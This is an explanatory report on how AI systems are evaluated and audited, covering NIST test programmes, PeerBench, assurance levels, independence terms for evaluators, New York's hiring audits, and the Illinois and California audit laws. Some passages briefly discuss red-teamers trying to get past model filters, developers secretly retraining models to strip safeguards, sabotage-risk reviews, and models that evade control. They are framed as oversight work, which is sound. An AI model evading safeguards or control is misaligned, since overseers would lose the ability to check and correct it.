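The groups want evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and employment to test for disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment occurs when a model gives different answers to people who differ only in a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact is a difference in outcomes between demographic groups, which can arise even if the model is not given anyone's race. They also ask for benchmarks made for these fields, results broken down by demographic group, and monitoring after a system goes into use.

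In the housing trial, staff who read the raw data found invented information and broken prompt templates that automatic scoring had missed. The evaluation also relied on an AI judge that its provider could withdraw at any time, which would break the test and make later scores hard to compare with earlier ones.

The coalition wants NIST to "require" certain tests, but AI 800-2 is voluntary, so NIST could only recommend them. Evaluators need no new law to act on the coalition's request to name discrimination as a possible objective.

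The Box Commons points out that the draft has no guidance on how often to repeat a test or what should trigger a new one. Insurers and certifiers increasingly use evaluation results, and a certificate based on last year's test may describe a model that its developer has since changed.

### Running models on hidden data

An evaluator who follows all this advice will still get an inflated score if the model has seen the questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which GPT-4 could supply hidden MMLU answer options in 57% of cases, well above chance. NIST now runs a programme that uses no public questions.

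The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) began in July 2026. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes two kinds of participant. Data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST runs on the hidden data in a closed environment with common metrics and scoring. NIST's *AITE Overview* and *AITE Test Results* describe the programme's first three tests.

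| Test | What the model has to do | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Look at part of a chart of a tiny electronic device and give the probabilities that it shows two dots, one or none | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Human genome | Look at an image of a stretch of genome and decide whether every listed variant is correct | 10,000 | Average of two error rates |
| Public safety | Look at three video frames and decide whether they show evidence of an emergency or similar event | 3,000 | Weighted sum of two error rates |

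Plain accuracy can favour a model that always gives the more common answer, as the hiring example showed, but averaging the two error rates avoids this. If the variants are all correct in 90% of the genome images, a model that always answers "correct" rejects none of the good images but accepts all of the bad ones, so its average error rate is (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, the same as random guessing. The public safety test weights the two errors, because missing an emergency and raising a false alarm may not be equally harmful.

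NIST publishes every submitted model's result, with a 95% confidence interval and the name of the organisation behind the model, so a developer can't hide a bad score after entering. But entry is voluntary, and a developer that expects a bad score can choose not to enter. AITE can therefore only partly solve selective reporting.

The programme is still small. It launched with results from one openly available example model, and NIST scheduled the evaluation period to start in August 2026. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests over four phases but gives no dates for them. It warns in its *FAQs* that results on the current tasks may not carry over to new ones, and that a score is not an endorsement. For now, AITE is more useful as evidence that a public body can organise sealed tests than as a source of rankings.

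### An exam run by many examiners

AITE relies on one trusted institution, whereas Wohnig and colleagues propose spreading that trust among many. Their system, PeerBench, is based on the university entrance exam, with secret questions, identical conditions and new questions each time. It exists only as a prototype.

The examiners, whom they call validators, prove their identity and deposit money that they can lose for misconduct. A round lasts about a month:

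1. Each validator writes private questions and a scoring rule, then publishes a "hash" of them. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It does not reveal the text, but any later change to the text would produce a different code.
2. The validator puts the questions to the registered models, scores the answers and publishes hashes of those too. Only models released before the validators wrote the questions can take part.
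3. A public source of random numbers selects some of the questions. The validator reveals them, and other validators check them against the hashes and run them again.
4. At the end, validators publish all the questions and answers, retire the questions for good, and rate the quality of one another's tests.

A model's final score is an average weighted by those ratings. If *s* is its score on a test set and *q* is the quality of that set, then

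final score = (q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + …) / (q₁ + q₂ + …)

Suppose a model scores 80% on a set with a quality of 0.9 and 50% on one with a quality of 0.3. Its final score is (72 + 15) / 1.2 = 72.5%, compared with a plain average of 65%.

Random checks make it risky to invent results. If a validator faked the answers to 10 of 100 questions and had to reveal 20 at random, the chance of revealing at least one fake would be about 90%. But a mismatch would not prove fraud because, as earlier sections showed, the same model can give different answers when somebody else hosts it or when its output is partly random.

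A more serious limit of the hashes is that they prove only that a validator did not change the questions. The validator could still have sent them to a friendly developer before the round. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that their protection against training on the questions assumes honest validators. They hope to catch collusion when one validator's scores differ from everyone else's, but such a difference could also mean that the validator had written a more original test.

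The prototype also falls short of the recommended sealed environment. Validators send questions to a service that the developer operates, so the developer can see them as they arrive. Retiring the questions after one round makes seeing them much less useful, but it would not stop a developer from secretly switching the service to a stronger model during the exam. AITE avoids this problem if NIST keeps custody of the submitted model.

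Wohnig and colleagues leave a collusion-resistant scoring system to future work. They present no trial showing that PeerBench gives more accurate rankings than existing benchmarks, so it is best read as a design. They also suggest that NIST could host such a service, which would combine the two approaches.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders were able to find many of the known faults in benchmarks because the questions were public. Truong and colleagues needed both the questions and many models' answers to find wrong answer keys in GSM8K. In a permanently secret test, a wrong key could lower the scores of good models for years. AITE's participants would see a low score but could not tell whether the model or the key was at fault.

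Biased selection is even harder to detect from outside. Wohnig and colleagues describe two models, A and B, that each solve half of all possible questions. If a test contains only questions that A solves and B fails, A scores 100% and B scores 0%, although every question is sound. They argue that Humanity's Last Exam has a milder form of this bias, because its organisers kept only questions that a chosen group of models had failed. That puts those models at a disadvantage against any model outside the group. Critics could make this argument because the organisers had explained how they chose the questions.

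Under PeerBench, the questions stay secret during the exam and are published afterwards with the answers. Wohnig and colleagues would also publish summaries of topics and difficulty with each test, and keep old questions available for practice. This seems better than permanent secrecy wherever new questions are easy to write, because outsiders can still find the errors, although a month later.

Constantly renewing the questions makes progress harder to follow, however. If the best score falls from 70% to 62% between rounds, the models may be weaker or the new questions may be harder. Running an unchanged model in both rounds would help to show which, but the prototype's rules do not yet provide for this.

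Some test data can never become public, even after a test ends. NIST wants AITE to handle sensitive government data eventually, and a hospital could not release its patients' scans. NIST has the advantage of not selling models, but even a neutral organisation can make mistakes in an answer key. Independent experts could inspect the questions and the answer key under a duty of confidentiality and publish their findings. Developers could also receive a few sample questions and the error rates for each type of question.

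Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on public and secret tests. A model that does much better on a public benchmark than on a secret one of the same kind and difficulty has probably seen the public questions or practised heavily on similar ones.

### A standard way to design a test

NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework, published as draft AI 200-2 in August 2026, helps an organisation design an assessment around its own needs. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests". AI 800-2 mostly assumes that the evaluator will pick an existing benchmark, and AITE gives every model the same benchmark.

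*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) names the framework's four stages. An organisation first sets out its objectives ("articulate and organize"), then decides what to measure and how ("define and construct"), runs the tests ("apply and measure"), and turns the results into information for a decision ("synthesize and interrogate"). According to NIST, the framework's "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts that the organisation wants to measure.

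The hospital with the hiring model might worry most about losing good nurses. It could score the model on old applications, then run a trial in which recruiters reread a sample of the rejections, and use both results to estimate how many good candidates the model misses. A bank that bought the same model might worry most about discrimination claims and test for discrimination instead.

Marks, a risk consultant, thinks this flexibility is the point. In his experience, organisations become good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He notes that NIST's draft warns of Goodhart's law and recommends several complementary methods, including tests in real conditions. He expects auditors, executives and regulators to press for a uniform version anyway. NIST's 2025 outline for a formal standard on AI testing takes a similar approach. NIST did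 not expect that standard to prescribe particular methods, because methods are changing quickly.

Results are harder to compare when each organisation designs its own assessment. If the hospital reports that the model passed and the bank reports that it failed, both may be right, and a third buyer learns little from either result without reading how each assessment was designed. A vendor could also design an easy assessment, follow all four stages and advertise the result. Marks suggests that anyone who relies on such a report should ask what the evaluators wanted to learn, why they chose those measurements, which assumptions affected the results and what they did not test.

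An organisation can combine these approaches. The hospital could use TEVV-Athlon to decide what it needs to know, follow AI 800-2 when it runs a benchmark to help find that out, and use its own past applications as a secret test. The result would suit the hospital's purpose, and the vendor could not have trained for the test, but no other hospital could repeat it without the same files.

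## How an AI audit works and where practice differs

Nobody outside the hospital can check a test that uses the hospital's own old applications. An audit addresses this by having an outsider examine the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion for others to rely on. Readers can rely on it only if they know what the auditor examined and what the auditor took on trust, and both vary widely between AI audits.

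Accountants already have a general framework for such work in ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains the standard's five roles. In the hiring example, the vendor is the responsible party because it owns the model. Someone, perhaps the vendor's own engineers, measures the model against criteria. The hospital commissions the work, and the audit firm gives the conclusion. The fifth role belongs to the intended users, such as the hospital's managers. BABL AI, which audits AI systems itself, thinks the field already has this structure but lacks the content to put into it.

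### Auditing a system and auditing a company

Some auditors study how a system behaves, as in the matched-application tests of hiring models. Others study how the company works, such as who approves a new version of the model, how complaints are handled and whether staff follow the written rules. A vendor can do well on one audit and badly on the other. For example, a vendor with an excellent approval procedure may still have a model that rejects good nurses, and a vendor whose current model is sound may have nobody checking the next version.

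Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the whole company as the main subject. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part examined and wrong about the company's overall risk. They describe four ways this happens:

- The auditor examines the company's best-known or best-behaved model, while a riskier one runs elsewhere, perhaps only for staff.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or an instruction after the test, so the conclusion no longer applies to the product that customers use.
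- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when software links many of its actions together.
- The public product is secure, but the files that contain the model are not. A thief could run a stolen copy without any of the safeguards.

Auditors who examine a single system could miss all four. Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that outside assessors concentrated on models and rarely examined safety culture, governance or controls across a company's whole platform.

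### From scope to follow-up

An audit begins with a decision about scope. For a financial auditor, the scope is mostly set in advance, since the subject is one company's accounts for one year. A security tester agrees on a list of machines to attack. An AI developer may have dozens of models, test versions and customer variants, and it knows far better than the auditor what the proposed scope leaves out. Brundage and colleagues suggest covering four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or sabotage, and harms from people's relationship with AI, such as emotional dependence. They leave out slower social changes, such as the loss of skills. They also ask auditors to list what the audit excluded and why.

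Next, the auditor needs criteria. A financial auditor can use accounting rules on when a company may record a sale, and a security auditor can use ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Brundage and colleagues find that the most advanced AI has no accepted criteria detailed enough to audit against. Auditors therefore have to combine regulations, industry practice and the company's own commitments. Relying on those commitments gives companies a reason to promise less, because weaker commitments make the audit easier to pass.

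The auditor then has to get access. If a company withholds records from its financial auditor, professional standards can require the auditor to qualify the opinion or decline to give one, which gives companies a reason to cooperate. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that AI developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Researchers who probe models without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to follow the financial practice and draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason.

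*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that contracts for evaluators who work inside a developer cover access rights, the handling of sensitive information, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection. Nobody can foresee every document an evaluator will need, so the contract also needs a way to grant more access later, though granting it too quickly could expose sensitive systems. Developers have good reason to control evaluators' notes, which could carry secrets out of the building, but an evaluator who can keep notes only with the developer's permission is hardly independent.

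Gathering evidence is harder in an AI audit than in older kinds of audit. A financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm a balance, and someone who audits ordinary software can usually read the code. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* names three properties of AI that undermine such methods: the same input can produce different outputs, evaluators often cannot see how a model reached an answer, and systems increasingly act on their own. AI auditors also have few outside sources like the bank, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. They can partly compensate by rerunning a sample of the developer's tests, comparing what staff say in interviews with the records of past decisions, and checking that the model under test is the one customers use.

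The auditor must then judge whether the problems matter. Financial auditors use a threshold of "materiality", an amount large enough to affect a reader's decisions. AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. If the hiring model's recall falls from 60% to 58% after an update, it misses four more nurses out of every 200 good candidates. One auditor could call that trivial and another could call it a finding without either breaking a rule. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in a draft and respond to its conclusions, and would keep those responses on record so that readers can see what changed.

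Financial audit reports follow a standard form, so readers notice an unusual sentence, but reports on AI differ so much that it is hard to tell what an omission means. Developers sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them or describing their methods. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the company's board the full report and the public a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

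AI audits differ most from financial audits in follow-up, because a developer may update a model within days, whereas last year's accounts do not change after the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose timing checks to match how fast things change. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, examine training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor behaviour and settings continuously. A certificate would state the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changed. Nobody has yet settled how large a change must be to require the auditor's return.

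### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, is meant to make the differences between audits visible. The group was led by AVERI, an auditing institute launched that month under Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI. The paper defines "frontier AI" as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and it focuses on developers that keep their models' weights private.

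It defines a frontier AI audit as one in which an outside party verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information", so running a public benchmark on a public product would not count.

The paper then defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and assumes less.

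| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model through an interface, its written reasoning, the ability to turn off filters, a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements are true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals, safety arguments without redactions, samples of training logs, staff interviews | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone |
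| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography |

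The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if large investments began soon, but they considered both dates uncertain.

A level describes how confident the auditor is in the audit's findings, whether they are good or bad. An AAL-3 audit could find with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. A company that advertises only that it "completed an AAL-3 audit" has therefore not disclosed what the audit found about its safety.

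At AAL-1, a reader may conclude that the auditors found no glaring problem in one system during a short period. At AAL-2, auditors have checked important claims themselves, so a reader can also rule out much carelessness, such as a company reporting only its best test results. AAL-3 is meant to expose most deliberate concealment, including undisclosed large training runs. AAL-4 should convince even a reader who believes the company would cheat at every opportunity. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 with the verification of arms-control treaties and think agreements between the United States and China might one day need it.

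### One claim at the lowest and highest levels

Suppose a developer states that none of its models will give a criminal substantial help with a cyberattack.

At AAL-1, a small team has three weeks with the developer's main product. It turns off the filters and gives the model 40 private hacking tasks, of which the model completes 12. The team then turns the filters back on, tries to get around them, and sees no successes in 40 tasks. This is useful evidence that the filters work. But if the tasks are independent and typical of what criminals would ask, no successes in 40 is still consistent with a true success rate of about 7%, since

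(1 − 0.07)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05

A determined criminal could also spend longer than three weeks looking for a way past the filters. The claim covered all the developer's models, but the team tested only one. The team took the developer's word that customers use the same version with the same filters, and that no stronger model is running inside the company. It can conclude only that it found no way past this product's filters in the time available.

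At AAL-4, the auditors would try to account for every model and every copy. One method is to track how the company uses its computing power. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the auditors can match 99.9% of them to logged work, 72,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. If retraining a model to ignore its safeguards takes 5,000 chip-hours, the company could have done it 14 times in those unexplained hours. An employee could also carry a model out of the building on a memory stick, which would use almost no computing power.

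This is why the highest level needs several kinds of evidence at once. The auditors would check the hardware for tampering, arrive unannounced, offer rewards to whistleblowers and attack their own monitoring system to see whether it could be fooled. Separate teams would repeat the work independently. If these checks turned up nothing, a reader could believe the claim about every model without trusting the developer. The reader would still depend on the hacking tasks being a good test of "substantial help", and although more access makes a poor test easier to spot, someone would still have to design a better one.

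No audit has come close to this. Brundage and colleagues classify a 2025 review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as one of the first audits at AAL-1. METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that Anthropic's models might commit sabotage. Three METR employees co-wrote the paper, so the classification is not entirely independent. Brundage and colleagues also concede that some professions would not call work at AAL-1 an audit.

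METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because its work on them had consisted of informal pilots. Its more recent work is more formal. In October and November 2026, it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other on risks from automated research and development. Each review starts from a document the developer wrote, which makes the developer's claims easy to check but also means that the developer initially decides what those claims are.

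### Why access is not enough

By September 2026, important AI companies had committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make the results useful. An evaluator who reads whatever the company hands over has access, but has not necessarily tested anything. This distinction is easy to lose in debates about how much companies should open up.

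Take a company with a rule that every release must pass a safety review. It made 100 releases last year and skipped the review for five of them. If the company picks 20 records for the auditor to read, it can easily pick 20 good ones. If the auditor picks 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 68%

The auditor would have to read about 45 records to raise that to 95%. In both cases the auditor reads real company files, but only the random sample supports a conclusion about the other releases. That conclusion holds only if the list of 100 releases is complete, which is the hardest thing for auditors to establish.

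Technical access has the same weakness. An auditor might receive a model's internal activations but have no reliable way to interpret them. A later section covers how researchers test such interpretations. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see results, as researchers do in clinical trials. Otherwise an auditor with thousands of documents can nearly always find some that support a comfortable conclusion.

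Developers describe the purpose of outside assessment more modestly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that, "where appropriate", third parties can help confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supply expertise that a developer lacks. On this view, the developer's own team carries out the main assessments, first of the model's capabilities and then of its safeguards, and outsiders complement that work. This is a reasonable way to get expert help, but it lets the developer decide when an outside check is appropriate. A sceptical reader would want an audit especially when the developer would prefer to avoid one.

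### Terms for independent evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has tried to set a minimum for how evaluators and developers deal with each other. Its first standard, AEF-1 (2025), "minimum operating conditions for independent third party AI evaluations", covers this relationship and leaves the choice of tests to the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom helped write AEF-1, describe its main terms and draw on it throughout their proposal.

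| Subject | What AEF-1 asks for | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Payment that does not depend on the results; disclosure of conflicts of interest, including financial dependence | An evaluator who profits from good news |
| Access | Clear terms on permitted uses; freedom for evaluators to choose their methods and measures; disclosure of limits on access | A developer that allows only the tests it expects to pass |
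| Publication | Disclosure of who did the evaluation, what it covered and what restrictions applied to publishing it | A reader who mistakes silence for a clean result |

Disclosure is more practical than a strict rule because evaluators can start using it at once, even when a developer refuses to give them everything they want. Evaluators might report that they had two weeks, saw no internal documents and needed the developer's approval before publishing. Readers could then give the findings less weight. But disclosure does not improve the evaluation itself, and many readers will see only a headline that the model passed.

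Money is the hardest part of keeping an evaluator independent. A fixed fee prevents a developer from paying more for a better result, but the evaluator may still hope to be hired again. Financial auditing has a rule of thumb that a client threatens a firm's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An AI audit firm would struggle to stay below that because there are few frontier developers to audit. If it had five equally large clients and no other business, each would supply 20% of its income. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of work.

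They would prefer audits not to depend on payment by the audited company, and asked for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they would require someone else to pay. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) likewise treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems. For example, an industry-wide levy could pay for audits while an independent body assigned the auditors. That body would also have to be independent of the developers, or the developers would regain their lost influence through it.

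Auditors' investments and working relationships can create conflicts of interest. Many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies they would audit, and excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly, but would let other specialists take part if they disclose their holdings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends rotating evaluators, because people who work beside a company's staff for years may come to see things as the company does. Rotation takes extra time, because each new evaluator has to learn how the company works.

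Financial auditing shows that such rules help but are not enough. It has had standards, professional examinations and conflict-of-interest rules for decades, yet auditors still missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard. Many investors also believe an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, which auditors have never promised. Brundage and colleagues hope that stating an assurance level will narrow this "expectations gap" in AI.

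### What makes an assessment useful

AEF-1 is about whether readers can trust an evaluator, but a trustworthy evaluator may still answer a question that doesn't matter much. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important ways AI creates risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

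Each of these warnings implies a condition. Assessors need to look at how harm would come about, which for the hiring model includes how recruiters use its answers. They need to consider the people affected, such as rejected applicants, as well as the customer. And the result needs to have consequences for the company beyond a certificate it can show in court. The third condition is the most awkward for supporters of audits, because they present legal protection as one of the benefits for companies. Brundage and colleagues say an audit could help a company prove it took reasonable care, but they also warn against giving companies broad protection from liability in return for shallow audits.

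The Center for Democracy and Technology lists several proposals for assessing AI: independent audits of particular uses, private organisations that certify models, a single testing body, government approval before release, and evaluators placed inside companies. An audit of one use can closely examine its effects on people but may miss dangers in the underlying model. Evaluators inside a developer may learn a great deal about the model but nothing about how, for example, a hospital uses it. Several kinds of assessment may therefore be necessary, and someone has to check that together they cover every important risk.

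### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias and the employer has given the required notices. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

The audit is based on each group's selection rate, which is the share of the group that the tool selects. The auditor divides each group's rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. For example, if 250 women and 150 men apply for nursing jobs and the hiring model picks 75 of the women and 60 of the men, the selection rates are 30% and 40%, and the ratio for women is 0.75.

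- Selection rate for women: 75 / 250 = 30%
- Selection rate for men: 60 / 150 = 40%
- Impact ratio for women: 30 / 40 = 0.75

In American employment cases, a ratio below 0.8 often serves as a warning sign. The New York law requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum, so a company can comply even with a ratio of 0.25. The calculation covers only race and gender, so it would not show whether the model rejects older nurses or is bad at choosing nurses in general. For this reason, *Null Compliance* (2024) avoids the law's term "bias audit" and calls these examinations disparate impact studies.

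For that study, 155 student investigators looked for evidence of compliance by 391 employers in the law's early months. They found audit reports from 18 of them, or 4.6%, and the required notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers have considerable discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether an employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is not covered, or is ignoring the law. The study calls this "null compliance".

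Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by this measure, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them and published no audit. Readers cannot tell from the published reports which explanation is right, so even perfectly standardised audits could give a misleading picture of hiring tools in the city.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city enforced the law. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that city officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team checked the same companies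 and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the officials had missed. It also reports that only three of 12 test calls about the law reached the right office.

The Comptroller identified 17 potential violations but did not confirm them. Still, two public bodies reviewed the same companies under the same law and reached very different results, which suggests that standardising the audit achieves little unless officials also agree on how to check it. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city accepted most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, and they advise employers to expect stricter enforcement.

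The Center for Democracy and Technology cites the New York law as an audit requirement that seems too narrow to change what employers do. The evidence only partly supports this. The law's narrow scope explains why an audit misses age discrimination, but the small number of published reports could equally be due to weak enforcement. A broader law with the same enforcement might have produced longer reports from the same 18 employers.

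New York at least specified a calculation and required publication, while auditors elsewhere often work without either requirement. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* summarises several surveys of the field, which found that auditors lack shared standards, tools and legal protection, and that most of the work happens in well-resourced places. People from the Global South are under-represented among those who assess the social effects of AI. A uniform procedure developed by today's auditors might therefore reflect a fairly narrow range of experience.

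### Would a uniform audit become a checklist?

Critics of standardised audits fear that companies will learn to satisfy the procedure without becoming safer. Brundage and colleagues take this concern seriously for two reasons. One is Goodhart's law, which also threatens compulsory benchmarks. The other is that standards take years to change, while AI can change within months, so an auditor could follow a standard correctly but check for outdated risks. They see a similar weakness in financial auditing, where attention to procedure can distract auditors from larger problems.

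Their main reply is to fix the goals and leave the methods flexible. A standard could require auditors to find out whether a model gives criminals substantial help with cyberattacks, without listing the prompts to use. The steps of the audit and the structure of the report would be the same everywhere, but auditors could choose their tests and widen the scope if they found something suspicious. Security testers already work this way. They follow common rules about permission and reporting, but look for whatever weaknesses they can find.

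A second reply is to keep the tests secret from the company. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports on AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry group MLCommons administers privately, with reserve prompts it can swap in. Moving a test to the developer's computers would, on its own, expose it to the developer, but technical methods can now protect both sides. Three Google DeepMind researchers wrote of one such arrangement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

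These replies reduce the danger, but the more freedom auditors have, the harder it is to compare their conclusions and the more a company gains by looking for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and would have their proposed "auditor of auditors" inspect audits, partly by having a second auditor repeat one with the same access. This is a better safeguard than requiring more tests, because it checks the auditor's judgement. But repeating an audit roughly doubles its cost, so the body could repeat only a sample.

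New York's experience gives the critics limited support. The city's audit is almost a pure checklist, and it misses important kinds of bias. But the most serious failures there happened because employers could decide that the law did not apply to them, and because officials overlooked problems that another team found. A more flexible audit would have fixed neither, and it would have made the published ratios harder to compare.

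Repeated audits could also show how much uniformity the field needs. Suppose two teams separately check the same 100 safeguards at one company, and each passes 90 of them. They would agree on about 82 by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so agreement on only 85 would suggest that the criteria were too vague. If they agreed on 98 while using different methods, there would be little reason to impose a single method. Brundage and colleagues want someone to fund and publish measures of audit quality, including agreement between auditors.

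## Laws that call for audits and standards not yet written

Lawmakers have begun to regulate AI audits before auditors have agreed on what a good audit is. In July 2026 Illinois adopted a law that will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and in September California adopted two laws on who may do such audits. All three laws rely on AI auditing standards that are still unfinished. The European Union planned to have its standards ready before the legal duties began, but they came so late that it postponed the deadlines.

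### Illinois requires an audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

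The audit duty starts on the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Only Illinois's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

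The auditor checks compliance with the part of the law that deals with frameworks. That part lists ten subjects a framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased models and the use of third parties to assess risk, but it does not set the thresholds. For example, one developer's framework could rule out releasing a model that completes more than 20% of a set of bioweapons tasks, while a rival's framework puts the limit at 60%. Both can pass the audit if they keep to their limits, even if the rival's model is far more dangerous. The auditor must judge whether a company did what it promised, but the law does not clearly require a judgement on whether the promise was good enough.

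The law is also vague about how to audit. Auditors must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that has an established meaning for American financial accounts. Those standards cover matters such as planning, evidence and reporting, but not how to judge whether a test for bioweapons knowledge was any good. The law does not name a standard that covers this.

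Auditors must also state in their report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations". The law defines neither term, and AI auditors have no agreed threshold of materiality.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who know about frontier model safety. No public body has to confirm this in advance, so in practice the developer decides whether a firm is competent when hiring it, and officials could challenge the choice only later.

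The rules on access are more specific. The auditor gets everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published in redacted form. But the developer may require the auditor to read material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions make it harder for the auditor to keep evidence for its findings and for a second auditor to check them.

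The final report must describe the method, the kind of information the auditor reviewed, the company's internal controls and any conflicts of interest among the audit staff. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions but must describe and justify them as far as it safely can.

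These reports could help anyone writing a standard, who will have real examples to compare if several auditors have to explain publicly how they examined the same kind of framework. But the auditors who write the first reports will have no such examples to follow.

### California regulates the auditors

California's two laws, by contrast, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, cover auditors at length but do not require any developer to hire one.

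The stricter of the two, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register by 1 January 2029. From that day, only those on the register may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A private test that a hospital commissions for its own information would fall outside this definition.

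To register, an auditor submits its accreditations, the standards it uses and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or valid. The law does not require the agency to test those claims, so registration is closer to a business licence than to accreditation. The register must carry a notice that a listing is not a state endorsement. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to respond.

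AB 1405 requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" that suit the system, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This makes the law workable before the standards exist, but an auditor of an unusual system might have no external standard to meet. The law partly makes up for this by requiring every report to state what the auditor did not assess and where evidence or access was missing.

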